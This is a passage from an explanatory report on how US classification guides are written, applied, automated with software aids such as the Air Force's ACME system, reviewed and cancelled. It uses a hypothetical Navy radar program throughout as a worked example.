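- A writer may describe a system as "supersonic" in an open document, but its maximum speed is Secret.

Similarly, the first row of Petrel's performance table lets the Navy's press office state that the radar detects low-flying missiles in calm seas, while the rows below it rule out giving a distance or mentioning storms. Petrel's drafters should also list the antenna price and the drawings of the antenna mount as CUI. Otherwise a reader might assume that unclassified facts need no protection.

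### Facts that become secret in combination

Classification by compilation means classifying a combination of facts because together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The Navy might number its Petrel sites and use only the numbers in its maintenance schedule. The drafters could then write:

| Element of information | Classification |
|---|---|
| Location of a numbered Petrel site | Unclassified |
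| Date on which a numbered site will shut down for maintenance | Unclassified |
| A site's location together with a future shutdown date, if they show when a stretch of coast will be without radar cover | Secret |

An enemy would need both the map and the schedule to know where and when a radar will be off, and could then plan an attack through the gap.

The third row specifies that the location and shutdown date together reveal a gap in radar coverage. A reader can therefore see that it excludes a report on last year's maintenance, because the radar has long been running again, and a plan to shut down a radar whose neighbour covers the same water. If the row covered any document containing a location and a shutdown date, both would be Secret.

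One sample entry in the National Archives handbook lists a mission and a geographic location as Unclassified separately but Secret together, without explaining what the combination reveals. A reader has to guess whether the combination is still Secret when the location is vague or the mission is complete.

The Department of Defense also warns officials against classifying a collection of information merely because it is large. A thousand pages of Petrel's unclassified maintenance records, for example, don't become Secret just because there are so many of them. Officials must be able to describe the damage that disclosing the collection would do, as they must for any other fact.

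Only an original classification authority can classify a combination, so an analyst who first notices that the map and the schedule together reveal a gap can't add the row herself. In late 2026, ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance* still listed as current a 2017 notice on when a compilation of unclassified information needs an original classification decision and who must make it.

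### Coordination, core guides and interim guidance

Petrel's method of separating echoes might also help an aircraft find missiles above rough water. If the Air Force adopts it, two guides will cover the same secret. Before issuing their guide, Petrel's drafters must consult other organisations with similar programs, as well as both the office that handles foreign disclosure and the office that handles special access programs. They record these consultations on the form that registers the guide.

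If two organisations classify similar information at different levels, the Department of Defense requires both original classification authorities to know about the difference and both guides to address it accurately. In 2013 the department was more explicit. It told officials to resolve any conflict between guides and, where two sets of data were similar but not the same, to explain in the guide why their levels differed.

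When another guide already covers an item, drafters can refer to that guide instead of deciding again. They leave the reason and date blank and name the other guide in the remarks. The reader has to open a second document but will find the current decision there, whereas a copied row could go out of date.

When several organisations share many of the same facts, a core guide may work better. An official with jurisdiction over all of them signs a guide to the shared information, and each organisation adds an annex for its own. A core guide could classify Petrel's method once for the Navy and the Air Force. The Navy's annex would then cover the coastal sites, and the Air Force's would cover the aircraft's range and altitude.

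Intelligence agencies have tried to make their guides consistent by agreeing on shared principles. *Principles of Classification Management* applies to the whole intelligence community and asks agencies to incorporate its principles in their guides, but it creates no new classification standards. Two agencies could therefore adopt the same principles and still assign different levels to the same fact. A core guide leaves less room for disagreement because one official has set each fact's level for everyone.

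Sometimes a program needs to classify a fact before its guide can be revised. Suppose a test shows that Petrel loses track when two missiles approach close together. The official can classify that weakness in a memorandum before the engineers write up the test. This interim guidance must use the same table format as a guide, go through the same coordination and carry her signature. Her office must submit it to the department's central index.

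The one-year deadline for moving the decision into the guide limits how long readers have to consult two documents, one of which they may not know about. If other organisations have already approved the interim change, her office does not have to coordinate it with them again when it updates the guide.

### Why the public cannot read Defense guides

The Department of Defense sends its guides to organisations that use the information in them, and it lets offices protect an unclassified guide as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Its ban on public release was just as strict in 2013.

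The Petrel guide shows how even unclassified rows could help a rival. A foreign analyst who read the performance table would learn that the Navy protects the radar's performance in storms more strictly than in calm seas, even though no row discloses how the radar works or how far it can detect anything. He might conclude that the Navy has solved the problem that defeated his own laboratory. An unclassified guide becomes more useful to him when its drafters better explain the value of each secret.

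The rule also keeps the guide from people who mean the Navy no harm. A university researcher who studies echoes from waves can't look up whether her results are close to something the Navy considers secret. A journalist who receives a document marked Secret can't check whether the marking follows the guide. They have to infer the limits from what the department publishes and what it refuses to release. When it refuses, it may not say which row of the guide the official relied on.

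Other parts of the government have been more open. The Black Vault (2018), a website that publishes government records, reported that the FBI had released its classification guide in December 2017, a month after the site's request. The FBI also released its guide to automatic declassification, and the request remained open for further material. The release shows that an agency can make at least part of a classification guide public.

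NASA's *Handbook for Writing Security Classification Guides (SCG)* (2014) became public in May 2018, after John Greenewald requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It contains instructions and invented examples, so it shows how NASA taught people to write entries but not which space technologies the agency considered secret.

NASA's sample table is simpler than the Defense Department's. It has a topic number, an element, a reason, a column for the level and any special handling, and a duration, but no statements of value or damage and no approved open wording. A NASA guide can cover a single project or everything an office does. NASA's security office normally approves the guide after the head of the relevant technical directorate has agreed to its content.

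Some of the sample entries are very good. One makes certain weaknesses in a site's security Confidential for two years, or until one day after somebody fixes them, whichever comes first. A reader can check whether the repair has happened, and the secrecy ends when it no longer protects anything. Another entry covers general information about security weaknesses in ordinary work areas, which NASA treated as sensitive but unclassified, so readers can see that not every security weakness is classified.

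Other entries leave too much to the reader's judgment. One makes "specific details on sensitive aspects of joint projects" Confidential without explaining which aspects are sensitive, so two engineers on the same project could easily disagree about whether a launch date or a partner's budget qualifies. The entry on site security has a good declassification instruction, but its wording is ambiguous. It refers to weaknesses whose disclosure "could result in the loss, theft, or compromise of classified information". One reader may take those words as the reason for secrecy, while another may take them as a test to apply to each weakness, and so end up judging harm, which is the official's job.

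### Precision on paper and in practice

The Defense Department has long asked for precise guides, but its practice has not always matched. In *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information*, Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, compared the department's 2013 manual with its practice. He found the guidance detailed and helpful but concluded that it did not "accurately describe — or effectively regulate" the department's classification policy.

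According to the manual, intelligence budget information should generally be unclassified unless it revealed something about the mission and put a particular function at risk. Aftergood wrote that in practice the department classified this information by default. It had published the total for its Military Intelligence Program but announced that all the program's other budget figures would stay classified.

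The manual also distinguished sensitive intelligence sources, which officials should always classify, from conventional ones, which normally need no classification. Aftergood found hardly any sign that the department observed this distinction.

His budget example is stronger because it relies on the department's own public statement. The other depends on what an outsider could see. The department may have drawn the distinction in guides he could not read, although he would then have expected to see more public information about conventional sources.

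The 2025 manual's required format, ban on ranges, rows for unclassified facts and three explanatory statements make it harder to issue a vague entry. The Department of Defense also added instructions for the government-wide review of classification guidance, which Aftergood had noticed were missing from the 2013 version.

But both passages he criticised are still there, almost unchanged. The same appendix also lists intelligence budgets among the things intelligence officials normally consider classified. If a drafter cites that list to classify a budget figure and a colleague cites the general rule to release it, neither the new columns nor the three statements settle which of them is right.

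## Applying a guide to a document

Once the official has signed the Petrel guide, other people do nearly all the classifying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence told its staff in October 2010 that original classification was "rarely necessary". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained that most of the relevant information was already classified, so the office's staff mainly had to recognise secrets that somebody else had defined.

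### Marking a test report

Suppose Ana Moreno, a test engineer in the Navy's Petrel office, is writing a short report on a sea trial in April 2027. She first has to find the right guide. She can search the Defense Technical Information Center's index on the unclassified or the Secret network, and the center can usually send her a copy without asking the office that wrote the guide. If the guide is Top Secret, or too sensitive for the center to hold, she has to ask that office herself.

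Her own site should have a copy anyway. STIG Viewer's *Classification Guides Must be Available for Programs and Systems* (2025) reproduces a Defense Department checklist that inspectors use to confirm that a site holds every guide for its programs. Employees who work with a system should also have access to its guide and to training in how to use it.

Moreno then compares each portion of her report with the guide's tables. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, charts and bullet points count too. She puts the abbreviation (U), (C), (S) or (TS) in front of each one.

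| Portion of the report | What Moreno finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Title: Results of the April Sea Trial | That the Navy is building the radar is Unclassified | (U) |
| 1. Petrel detected a low-flying target in calm water. | Detection in calm seas, without a distance, is Unclassified | (U) |
| 2. It first detected the target at 24 kilometres. | The distance in calm seas is Confidential until 1 October 2036 | (C) |
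| 3. It still detected the target after a storm blew up. | Detection in storms is Secret until 1 October 2041 | (S) |
| 4. The transmitter's peak power was 60 kilowatts. | Two guides give different levels | Unsettled |
| 5. The radar took 40 minutes to restart after a power cut. | No entry | Unsettled |

How she divides the text into paragraphs affects who can read it. If she combined the first three, the resulting paragraph would be Secret, and readers couldn't tell from the mark that the calm-water result is harmless. If she keeps them separate, a colleague can copy the first into an open document.

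The report as a whole takes the level of its most sensitive portion, so Moreno puts "Secret" at the top and bottom of the first page. On each inside page she may use either the highest level on that page or the level of the whole report. If the first three paragraphs were the entire report, she would finish with these lines:

- **Classified By:** Ana Moreno, Test Engineer, Petrel Program Office
- **Derived From:** Petrel Coastal Radar Security Classification Guide, Department of the Navy, 1 October 2026
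- **Declassify On:** 20411001

The last line is the declassification date, 1 October 2041. The distance in paragraph 2 stops being secret five years earlier, but ISOO requires the whole document to carry the longest classification period that applies to anything in it. Under the regulation, a derivative document also does not state the reason for classification, so a reader who wonders why the storm result is secret must look it up in the guide.

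### Two entries that conflict

Petrel's transmitter comes from an older radar, Gannet, which has its own guide. The Petrel guide lists the transmitter's peak power as Unclassified, while the Gannet guide lists it as Confidential. Moreno must respect the original classification decision, but two officials have made different decisions about the same fact.

The regulation's section on derivative classification has no rule for two guides that put the same fact at different levels, although the regulation does have a rule for sources with different dates. The prudent course is to mark paragraph 4 Confidential for now and call the contact named in each guide, so that the two officials can agree on the level. If Moreno chose the lower level and emailed the figure, she could not take it back if the Gannet official was right.

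Because she now relies on two guides, she changes the "Derived From" line to "Multiple Sources" and attaches a list of both. If the Gannet entry runs until 2045, the "Declassify On" date for the whole report also becomes 2045, four years later than before, solely because of a figure that Petrel's own official considers harmless.

### A fact the guide leaves out

Paragraph 5 is harder because Moreno has no entry to follow. She should check whether the guide covers restart time under another heading, such as weaknesses or maintenance, and whether a different guide covers it. Northrop Grumman's *Derivative Classifier* (2023), a training document for the defence contractor's staff, says that a classifier who can't point to a documented source probably can't classify the information.

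That test doesn't make the restart time safe to release. An enemy who knew that Petrel takes 40 minutes to restart after a power cut might attack the power supply first. If Moreno thinks the figure needs classification, she must protect it as if it were already classified and send it to an official who can decide whether to classify it. She can't mark it "(S)" and cite the Petrel guide, because the guide doesn't classify it. If she sees no danger in the figure, she can mark it Unclassified, though she still needs a review before publishing it.

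Likewise, she can apply the guide's row on site locations and shutdown dates herself, but she must refer any sensitive combination that the guide doesn't cover to an official with original classification authority.

### Emails and databases

Moreno sends the report to a colleague over the Secret network. She marks the subject line for its own content, so "Results of the April Sea Trial" is Unclassified even though the attachment is Secret. Her colleague replies, "Thanks, see you on Tuesday." His sentence is Unclassified, but his email's overall marking must reflect the whole string of messages and attachments, so he marks the email Secret.

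Nobody has made a mistake, but the system now holds another Secret email whose only new content is a meeting date. Anyone who measures government secrecy by counting classified documents will count both this email and the report. The reply's portion marks do at least show later readers which sentence is unclassified.

Databases cause a similar problem when the software can't determine the classification level of a particular search result. By default, it should then display the highest level of anything in the database, with a warning. The regulation forbids people to use such a result as a source for marking other documents and requires them to use the guide instead. It also bars them from relying on wikis and blogs that lack proper markings, since the text may change after somebody cites it.

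### How guides reach contractors

Engineers at Petrel's antenna maker will write about the radar every day, but the company didn't write the guide and can't issue one. The Navy gives the company its instructions by attaching a DD Form 254 to the contract. This form, the contract's security classification specification, sets out what classified information the company will need and which guidance it must follow. If the company hires a machine shop for classified work, it passes on the relevant instructions in a form it prepares itself.

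Northrop Grumman's *Derivative Classification Training* (2021) allows employees to classify information based on the guide, the DD Form 254 or source documents, but not on hearsay. If a Navy officer mentions over lunch that an antenna's weight is probably Secret, an engineer should look for the entry in the guide before marking anything.

The form gives the company a reliable starting point, but it can become outdated. If the Navy revises the guide to make the antenna's weight Unclassified, the contract may still refer to the old edition. The antenna maker, following its contract, will then keep marking the weight Secret, while Moreno, following the new edition, will put the same number in an unclassified report.

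### Copying from an earlier document

People may also mark a new document by copying the markings from an older classified one. This is quicker than searching a guide, and sometimes the older document is all they have. But they also copy any mistakes in those markings.

Suppose a Navy briefing dated 3 February 2027 states that Petrel detects low-flying missiles in calm water. Its writer wrongly marked the statement Secret and forgot to add a declassification date. A budget analyst repeats the statement in a summary and cites the briefing. He follows ISOO's rule for a source with no declassification instruction and sets the summary's declassification date 25 years after the date of the briefing.

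| Writer | Source | Level | Declassify on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno | Petrel guide | Unclassified | Not needed |
| Author of the briefing | None that fits | Secret | Missing |
| Budget analyst | The briefing | Secret | 3 February 2052 |
| Reader of the analyst's summary | The summary | Secret | 3 February 2052 |

The analyst has made a careless mark look complete. If the briefing had no date either, he would have to count the 25 years from the day he wrote his summary.

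Later writers also find it harder to trace the error. When a source is marked "Derived From: Multiple Sources", the next writer cites that document instead of repeating the phrase. A reviewer may have to work back through several documents before reaching a guide or discovering that no guide supports the marking. If the analyst had checked the Petrel guide, he would have found the error at once.

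### How often classifiers get it wrong

In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force blamed outdated tools for high error rates and frequent over-classification, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Lawrence gives no figure for either, and the Air Force was arguing for a replacement system at the time.

A better way to measure accuracy is to give several people the same text and compare their answers with an agreed one. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes two such tests at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. The participants were technical experts whose job includes reviewing documents against guides, whereas at the Defense Department an engineer like Moreno marks her own writing. The researchers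 wanted to know whether software suggestions would help.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 7 |
| Material | 24 excerpts of about ten lines | Up to 16 documents of 1 to 113 pages |
| Classified and unclassified texts | 16 and 8 | 12 and 4 |
| Texts shown without a suggestion | A quarter | Half |
| Access to the guide on screen | No | Yes, in interactive form |

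For security reasons, the researchers reported changes in accuracy instead of the actual scores, but these changes still put a rough upper limit on how well the experts did without help. In the second experiment, correct suggestions raised accuracy on classified documents by 100 percent. If this means that the average score doubled, the unaided experts were fully right on at most half of those documents, since nobody can score above 100 percent. The margin of error on the improvement ran from 43 to 157 percent, and even with a 43 percent improvement, the unaided score could not have been higher than about 70 percent.

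Those are poor scores for specialists, though the test was strict and the sample tiny. An answer counted as right only if both the level and the category were correct, so someone who recognised a secret but put it in the wrong category was marked wrong. The participants also couldn't consult colleagues, as they would at work. Stites and colleagues warn that their results do not represent classifiers' real performance. The scores also don't show whether the experts more often classified too high or too low, so they can't be used to estimate over-classification.

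### Vague guides or bad incentives

One explanation for over-classification is that guides leave too much to the reader's judgment. An engineer who finds only "sensitive technical details: Secret" will probably mark anything technical Secret. ISOO's inspections support this view, since they found many guides without a proper level for each entry. So does the Army's 2006 remark that the descriptions of damage at the three levels are subjective. FAS (2006) reported that the Army issued a standard method for making what its intelligence chief called "an objective decision about a subjective issue". If officials trained in such decisions need a method, Moreno can't reasonably be expected to estimate the damage herself when a row is vague.

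The other explanation is that people would mark too much even with good guides because they, like the officials who write the guides, have more to fear from marking too little. If Moreno marks the restart time Secret when it is harmless, a few colleagues will have trouble getting her report, but if she marks it Unclassified when an enemy could use it, she may face a security investigation and lose her clearance, and with it her job.

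The rules allow penalties for both overclassifying and underclassifying information. Obama's order allows agencies to punish people who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of its rules, as well as those who disclose secrets. The Department of Defense's annual training for original classification authorities must cover the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for failing to classify information properly or to protect it. But overclassification is harder to detect. A Secret figure in an open email can set off an inquiry, while a harmless figure marked Secret looks like any other Secret figure until someone compares it with the guide.

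Poor training makes caution more attractive. In ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020), a lawyer wrote that many courses for people with clearances left the subject out. Until shortly before then, even the Defense component that ran much of the Pentagon's personnel security had not taught it to its employees. The gap came to light when the lawyer's office defended a client against the loss of a clearance. Like many others with clearances, the client had either never heard of derivative classification or couldn't explain it. A defence lawyer has reason to stress bad training, and one case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that employees can risk losing their clearances over a subject they were never taught.

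The Sandia experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers removed the usual penalties by assuring participants that nobody would mark or release a document based on their answers. In the first experiment, when the software wrongly labelled an unclassified text as classified, participants took longer but were not measurably less accurate. They were willing to overrule a false warning when they faced no penalty, but the experiment didn't test whether they would do so at work, with their clearances at stake. An agency could test this by giving one group of classifiers a vague guide and another a precise one, having both groups classify the same texts, and telling half of each group that security officers would review their answers.

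Each explanation fits different paragraphs of Moreno's report. The guide settles the first three, though she would have to guess if its entries were vaguer. Incentives matter most in the last two, where the guides conflict or have no entry. Better drafting can reduce such cases, but an engineer testing new equipment will keep finding things the drafters didn't foresee.

### Software that applies guides

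The Defense Department has wanted software to help with these decisions for years. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) described a request for a tool that would help set a document's classification level, decide who could open it and black out parts for readers with less access. In 2023 the Air Force hired Polysentry to develop a system for adding classification markings to complex documents, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023).

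Software needs guides in a format it can process, and the 2025 Defense manual requires officials to give the Defense Technical Information Center a machine-readable copy of each guide. These copies would be useful even without AI. A program that could search every row for "transmitter power" might have found the conflict between Petrel and Gannet before Moreno did.

#### Rules and learned patterns

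One kind of tool follows rules that people have taken from a guide. For Petrel, it might look for a distance near the words "detected" and "calm". When the tool suggests Confidential, it can show Moreno the row it used. If the rule is wrong, someone can fix it without changing the others.

Another kind of tool learns from documents that people have already marked. It may recognise a secret in wording that no rule covers, but it also repeats mistakes in the markings. If Navy writers have routinely marked harmless calm-water results Secret, the tool will learn to do the same. Training it on more documents won't correct this unless somebody first corrects the markings.

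In 2024 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on declassification, published a briefing by a University of Maryland laboratory that favoured the first approach. The researchers proposed giving each rule in a declassification guide its own model, so that a reviewer could see why the software had flagged a passage (PIDB, 2024). By contrast, they said, a single opaque model, such as a large language model, would need complete replacement if it were wrong. That overstates the difficulty. If a language model consults the guide each time it marks a document, the agency can change the model's instructions by changing the guide.

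The briefing also described a State Department model that scores each diplomatic cable. A cable that scores at least 0.9 should stay secret, one that scores 0.1 or less can be released, and a person reviews anything in between. The score doesn't indicate what makes a cable sensitive, so the Maryland team proposed adding its own models to supply the reason. The team also suggested testing its methods on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's guide, which would apply them to marking new documents instead of reviewing old secrets.

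#### How accurate the tools are

In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton tested how well several programs at MIT Lincoln Laboratory could identify the classification levels of declassified government documents. DeBERTa, a language model, performed best, but it identified only just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents. Its macro F1 score, which gives each level equal weight and counts both missed documents and false alarms, was 0.75 out of 1. Older statistical methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents.

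DeBERTa dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these results don't set a limit on what software can do. They also measure agreement with the original markings, some of which were probably wrong. A program that correctly identified an over-classified memo as harmless would lose points. Gelbard and Hamilton acknowledge the uncertainty in the human labels and suggest letting future models look up official classification guidance.

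Tests of this kind can also make software look better than it is, because a declassified document may still contain phrases such as "Sensitive But Unclassified", and a program can learn to spot those instead of judging the content. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) found three kinds of leftover clue in its collection and removed them before comparing programs. Moreno's draft has no markings until she adds them, so only a test without such clues shows how well a tool could help her.

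#### What suggestions do to the people who use them

The software's mistakes matter less if the person making the final decision catches them, but Stites and colleagues found that people don't always do so. Their first experiment used two tools, one that had learned key terms from marked documents and one built from the rules of a guide. Correct suggestions made the experts better at telling classified texts from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse.

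The most serious errors came when the first tool wrongly labeled a classified text Unclassified and supported the label with a score, a list of terms and highlighting. The experts' accuracy on classified texts fell by 25 percent in these cases, but did not fall significantly when the rule-based tool made the same mistake without an explanation. This result goes against the common hope that explanations help people catch a computer's errors. However, it comes from 14 people who each saw only a few such texts, and the two tools also differed in other ways.

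The second experiment was closer to real work. Correct suggestions cut the time experts took to reach a right answer on classified documents by 42 percent. Wrong suggestions did not clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because participants could check the guide beside the text. The measured gains from correct suggestions may be too high because the researchers used the real output of a rule-based tool. Its correct suggestions fell on documents it could handle, and some of those may have been easier for people too.

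Experts who accepted a wrong "Unclassified" suggestion were also more confident than those who rightly rejected one. Classifiers misled by the software may therefore feel no doubt, so an agency can't rely on them to ask for a second opinion. It could instead check a random sample of their decisions, including those where the classifier and the software agreed.

### The Air Force's ACME system

The largest attempt to automate the work is the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of ACME within six months, according to Lawrence. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the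 rollout on 24 November.

It isn't clear how much of ACME already exists. Feinberg's memo described it as a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force had created. But IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* shows that on 28 August the Air Force was still asking companies whether they had the technology for it. They had a week to reply. The request called for a system that would manage classification guidance from beginning to end and help the services share data quickly during operations. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use.

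The phrase "authoritative reference" could describe two different systems. In the first, officials would still make every decision, and ACME would store the results. Moreno could search one up-to-date collection instead of several guides, and the antenna maker would no longer work from an old edition. In the second, the software would also propose or make the original decisions. That would be a much bigger change, since the order reserves those decisions for people with written authority. Feinberg's wording fits the first system better, but the plan in the memo to "overhaul" classification could include the second.

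Even a simple store of decisions would carry risks. A mistaken entry would reach everyone at once, and the collection would attract spies because it would list in one place what the department most wants to hide.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-protection and help allies share information. He thought most information was not sensitive enough for one misclassification to be a great worry. But he warned that software could make mistakes faster than people do, and that an enemy might piece together a secret from many separate releases. He also questioned whether the trial was long enough.

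### Classified information in AI systems

Moreno cannot use a public chatbot to work out how to mark her draft. In Notice 2026-01, issued on 30 March, ISOO (2026) told agencies that their staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that has an internet connection, depends on infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connects to any environment not approved for such information. She would need to know that the draft contained neither before she could enter it. A marking tool therefore has to run on a network approved for the most sensitive text that anyone might give it.

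In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

ISOO advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before they allow protected information on an AI system, and to find out how the system handles what users type. It describes three types of system. Open systems may change as they take in new information, closed systems stay fixed until a developer alters them, and a third type draws on outside information but keeps the user's input within a set boundary. The difference would matter to Petrel even on an approved Secret network. If an open system took in from Moreno's reports which chip sets the radar's frequency, it might later reveal that fact to a British officer who has a Secret clearance but no right to know it.

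The notice governs where people may put protected information. It contains no rule on whether software may choose the markings or how accurate the software must be. If Moreno accepts a wrong suggestion from ACME, her name will still be on the "Classified By" line.

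## Reviewing, revising and cancelling a guide

The official who signed the Petrel guide on 1 October 2026 relied on what the Navy then knew about the radar and its rivals. The Department of Defense requires her to review the guide at least every five years, and sooner if policy or the program changes significantly. An official with many guides can spread the work by reviewing a fifth of them each year.

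Several things could force her to act before October 2031:

- The program changes. If the Navy switches to a chip that works across a wide band, the chip's model number no longer reveals Petrel's frequencies.
- A rival catches up. A foreign company might start selling a radar that finds missiles in storms.
- A secret gets out.
- The guide changes hands. If a reorganisation moves Petrel to another office, that office inherits the guide. A new owner outside the original official's organisation has 120 business days to reissue or rescind it.
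- Two guides conflict, as Petrel's and Gannet's do over the transmitter's power.

Engineers will often notice these changes before the official does, so ISOO encourages a guide's users to tell its originator when they learn something that suggests an entry should change. Users can also challenge the entry formally.

Staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, can search the agency's single classification guide online and propose changes through the same tool. According to the Department of Defense, NGA can revise its guidance in weeks or months instead of years, and it publishes a new edition about every six months.

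### Which changes need a signature

Staff can correct a guide's spelling, punctuation, spacing and capital letters without the official's signature, as long as the correction doesn't affect how anyone interprets an entry. The official must sign any change to what is classified, its classification level, how long it stays secret or who may receive it, and any rewording that clearly changes an entry's meaning. The official's office then sends the revised guide to the Defense Technical Information Center.

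Even a small edit to a guide can need a signature, because it can change what readers classify. Under the Petrel guide, a site's location "together with" a future shutdown date is Secret if the two reveal a gap in radar cover. If a clerk changed "together with" to "or", readers might start marking ordinary maps of the sites Secret.

Under the ISOO regulation, secrecy ends automatically on the date or event in the guide unless an official with jurisdiction extends it beforehand. The official can extend it up to 25 years from the date of the record, but must make reasonable attempts to notify all known holders.

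Once the date or event has passed, she must reclassify the information instead. If the government has already properly released it to the public, the head of the agency must approve the reclassification in writing, document by document. The agency must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is rarely possible once people have copied it from a website.

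### After a leak

Suppose a trade magazine reports in 2028 which chip sets Petrel's frequency. The official must check the classification level and duration she assigned to that fact and immediately reconsider them. The Defense manual gives her four choices, each of which could be justified in different circumstances.

| Decision | When it might suit Petrel's chip |
|---|---|
| Keep it Secret | The magazine names three possible chips, and rivals don't know which is right |
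| Downgrade it to Confidential | Most Petrel radars now use another frequency, so a jammer would affect only a few |
| Declassify it | The magazine prints a clear photograph of the chip inside the radar |
| Upgrade it to Top Secret | The Navy has since put the same chip in a far more important warning system |

The manual describes the last choice as rare. It also tells the official to consider countermeasures, which she can start before the damage assessment is complete. Replacing the chip might protect Petrel better than keeping the old chip's name secret, but she has to weigh the cost against the chance that the replacement will work.

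Like Heron's depth, the chip's identity stays Secret after a leak unless she declassifies it. Officials usually defend this rule by arguing that confirming a leak can do further harm. A foreign navy can't be sure the magazine is right, but an open Navy report naming the chip would remove the doubt.

The CIA made a similar argument in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a case about a detention site it had reportedly run in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the site, but the CIA said that confirming its location would damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. The Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm the location.

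The argument is strongest when a leak is vague or doubtful, and much weaker when authentic documents are available to everyone. The rule then mainly burdens the people who obey it. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office told federal employees that the cables were still classified and that they must not read them on unclassified government computers, although foreign officials could read them freely. Similarly, Moreno couldn't discuss the chip with an uncleared supplier who had read the magazine, or publicly correct a mistake in the article.

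Trying to restore secrecy can increase the harm. If the National Archives has released a record that someone declassified without authority, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) requires the responsible official to consider whether withdrawing it would significantly reduce the harm or just attract attention.

### One entry over ten years

Now suppose there is no leak. The guide keeps the chip's identity Secret until Petrel's first deployment or 1 October 2036, whichever comes first. The Navy deploys the radar in the fourth year, and the official misses the review in the fifth.

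| Date | What happens | Status of the chip's identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | The official signs the guide | Secret |
| May 2028 | Moreno and a budget analyst each name the chip in a document | Secret |
| 1 October 2030 | The Navy deploys Petrel | Declassified |
| 1 October 2031 | The official misses the five-year review | Declassified, but the guide still lists it as Secret |
| June 2033 | She reviews the guide and changes the row to Unclassified | Declassified |
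| 1 October 2036 | The latest possible date passes | No change |

The chip's identity stops being secret on the day of deployment, even if nobody has updated the guide. Missing the review doesn't make the identity secret again or declassify anything else. But people who don't know about the deployment will keep marking the identity Secret, and the official has missed a chance to correct them.

After the deployment, each holder has something different to do:

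- **The official** should revise the row and send out the new edition without waiting for the five-year review.
- **The budget analyst** can see from the "Declassify On" line of his document that deployment ends the secrecy, because the chip is the only secret in it. He should ask the guide's contact whether the deployment counts and whether anyone extended the secrecy beforehand. If nobody did, he can treat the document as declassified.
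- **Moreno** has a harder task because her report also describes Petrel's performance in storms, which is Secret until 2041. Her "Declassify On" line gives only the later date, so she has to check the guide to discover that the chip is no longer secret. The report as a whole stays Secret.
- **The antenna maker** should ask the Navy to update its contract instructions if they still refer to the old guide.

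None of them may publish the chip's name yet, because the Department of Defense requires a release review even for declassified information. Release can come years after declassification. In 2008 the government declassified the fact that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, used radar satellites. In 2012 the office released a large collection of records about QUILL, a radar satellite that flew in 1964, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results*.

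A reader in 2032 could tell from several signs that the Petrel guide was out of date. The cover shows no review in the past five years, and the chip's row still lists as upcoming a deployment that has already happened. The contact may have changed jobs, or a foreign catalogue may contradict the reason for keeping a fact secret.

A recent review date is weak evidence that a guide is up to date, since the official must add a new date even if she changes nothing. In its *Final Report* (2012) on an earlier review, the Department of Defense said that 97 percent of its guides had been "updated and/or declared current". That figure doesn't show how many guides officials had changed.

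### When a guide may be cancelled

The 2025 Defense manual allows an official to cancel a guide only if all the information it classifies has been declassified, or if a new guide covers that information and nobody is reasonably likely to need to mark anything the new guide leaves out.

The end of a program is therefore not enough reason to cancel its guide. If the Navy scrapped Petrel, the method for separating echoes could still help a rival, so the Navy would have to keep the guide in force or move its entry on the method to another guide.

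Suppose the Navy merges the Petrel guide into one for all coastal radars, and the drafters accidentally omit the radar's difficulty with two missiles flying close together. Cancelling the old guide doesn't declassify that weakness. Existing reports about it remain Secret until their declassification date, and writers can still copy their markings. But a writer who has only the new guide won't find an entry for the weakness and may treat it as unclassified. Before cancelling a guide, the official should therefore check that another guide covers every fact that still needs protection, and explicitly declassify the rest.

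### The review of all guides

Besides keeping individual guides current, each agency with original classification authority must carry out a fundamental classification guidance review at least every five years. ISOO requires agencies to ask at least four questions:

- Does the guidance fit current operations and technology?
- Does the information still meet the standards for classification, and what damage would disclosure be likely to cause?
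- Do the right people receive the guidance in time, and does it work for them?
- Do recent classification decisions follow the guide's intent on what is secret, at which level and for how long?

The Defense manual adds questions about conflicts with other guides and about new threats, but its list of minimum questions omits the check on recent decisions, which the ISOO regulation still requires. That check is the best way to find out that readers misunderstand an entry.

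When agencies review their classification guides, they must involve their own experts and, where practicable, outside experts and users. They report the results to the U.S. Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) and publish an unclassified version of the report, unless the existence of the guide or program is itself secret.

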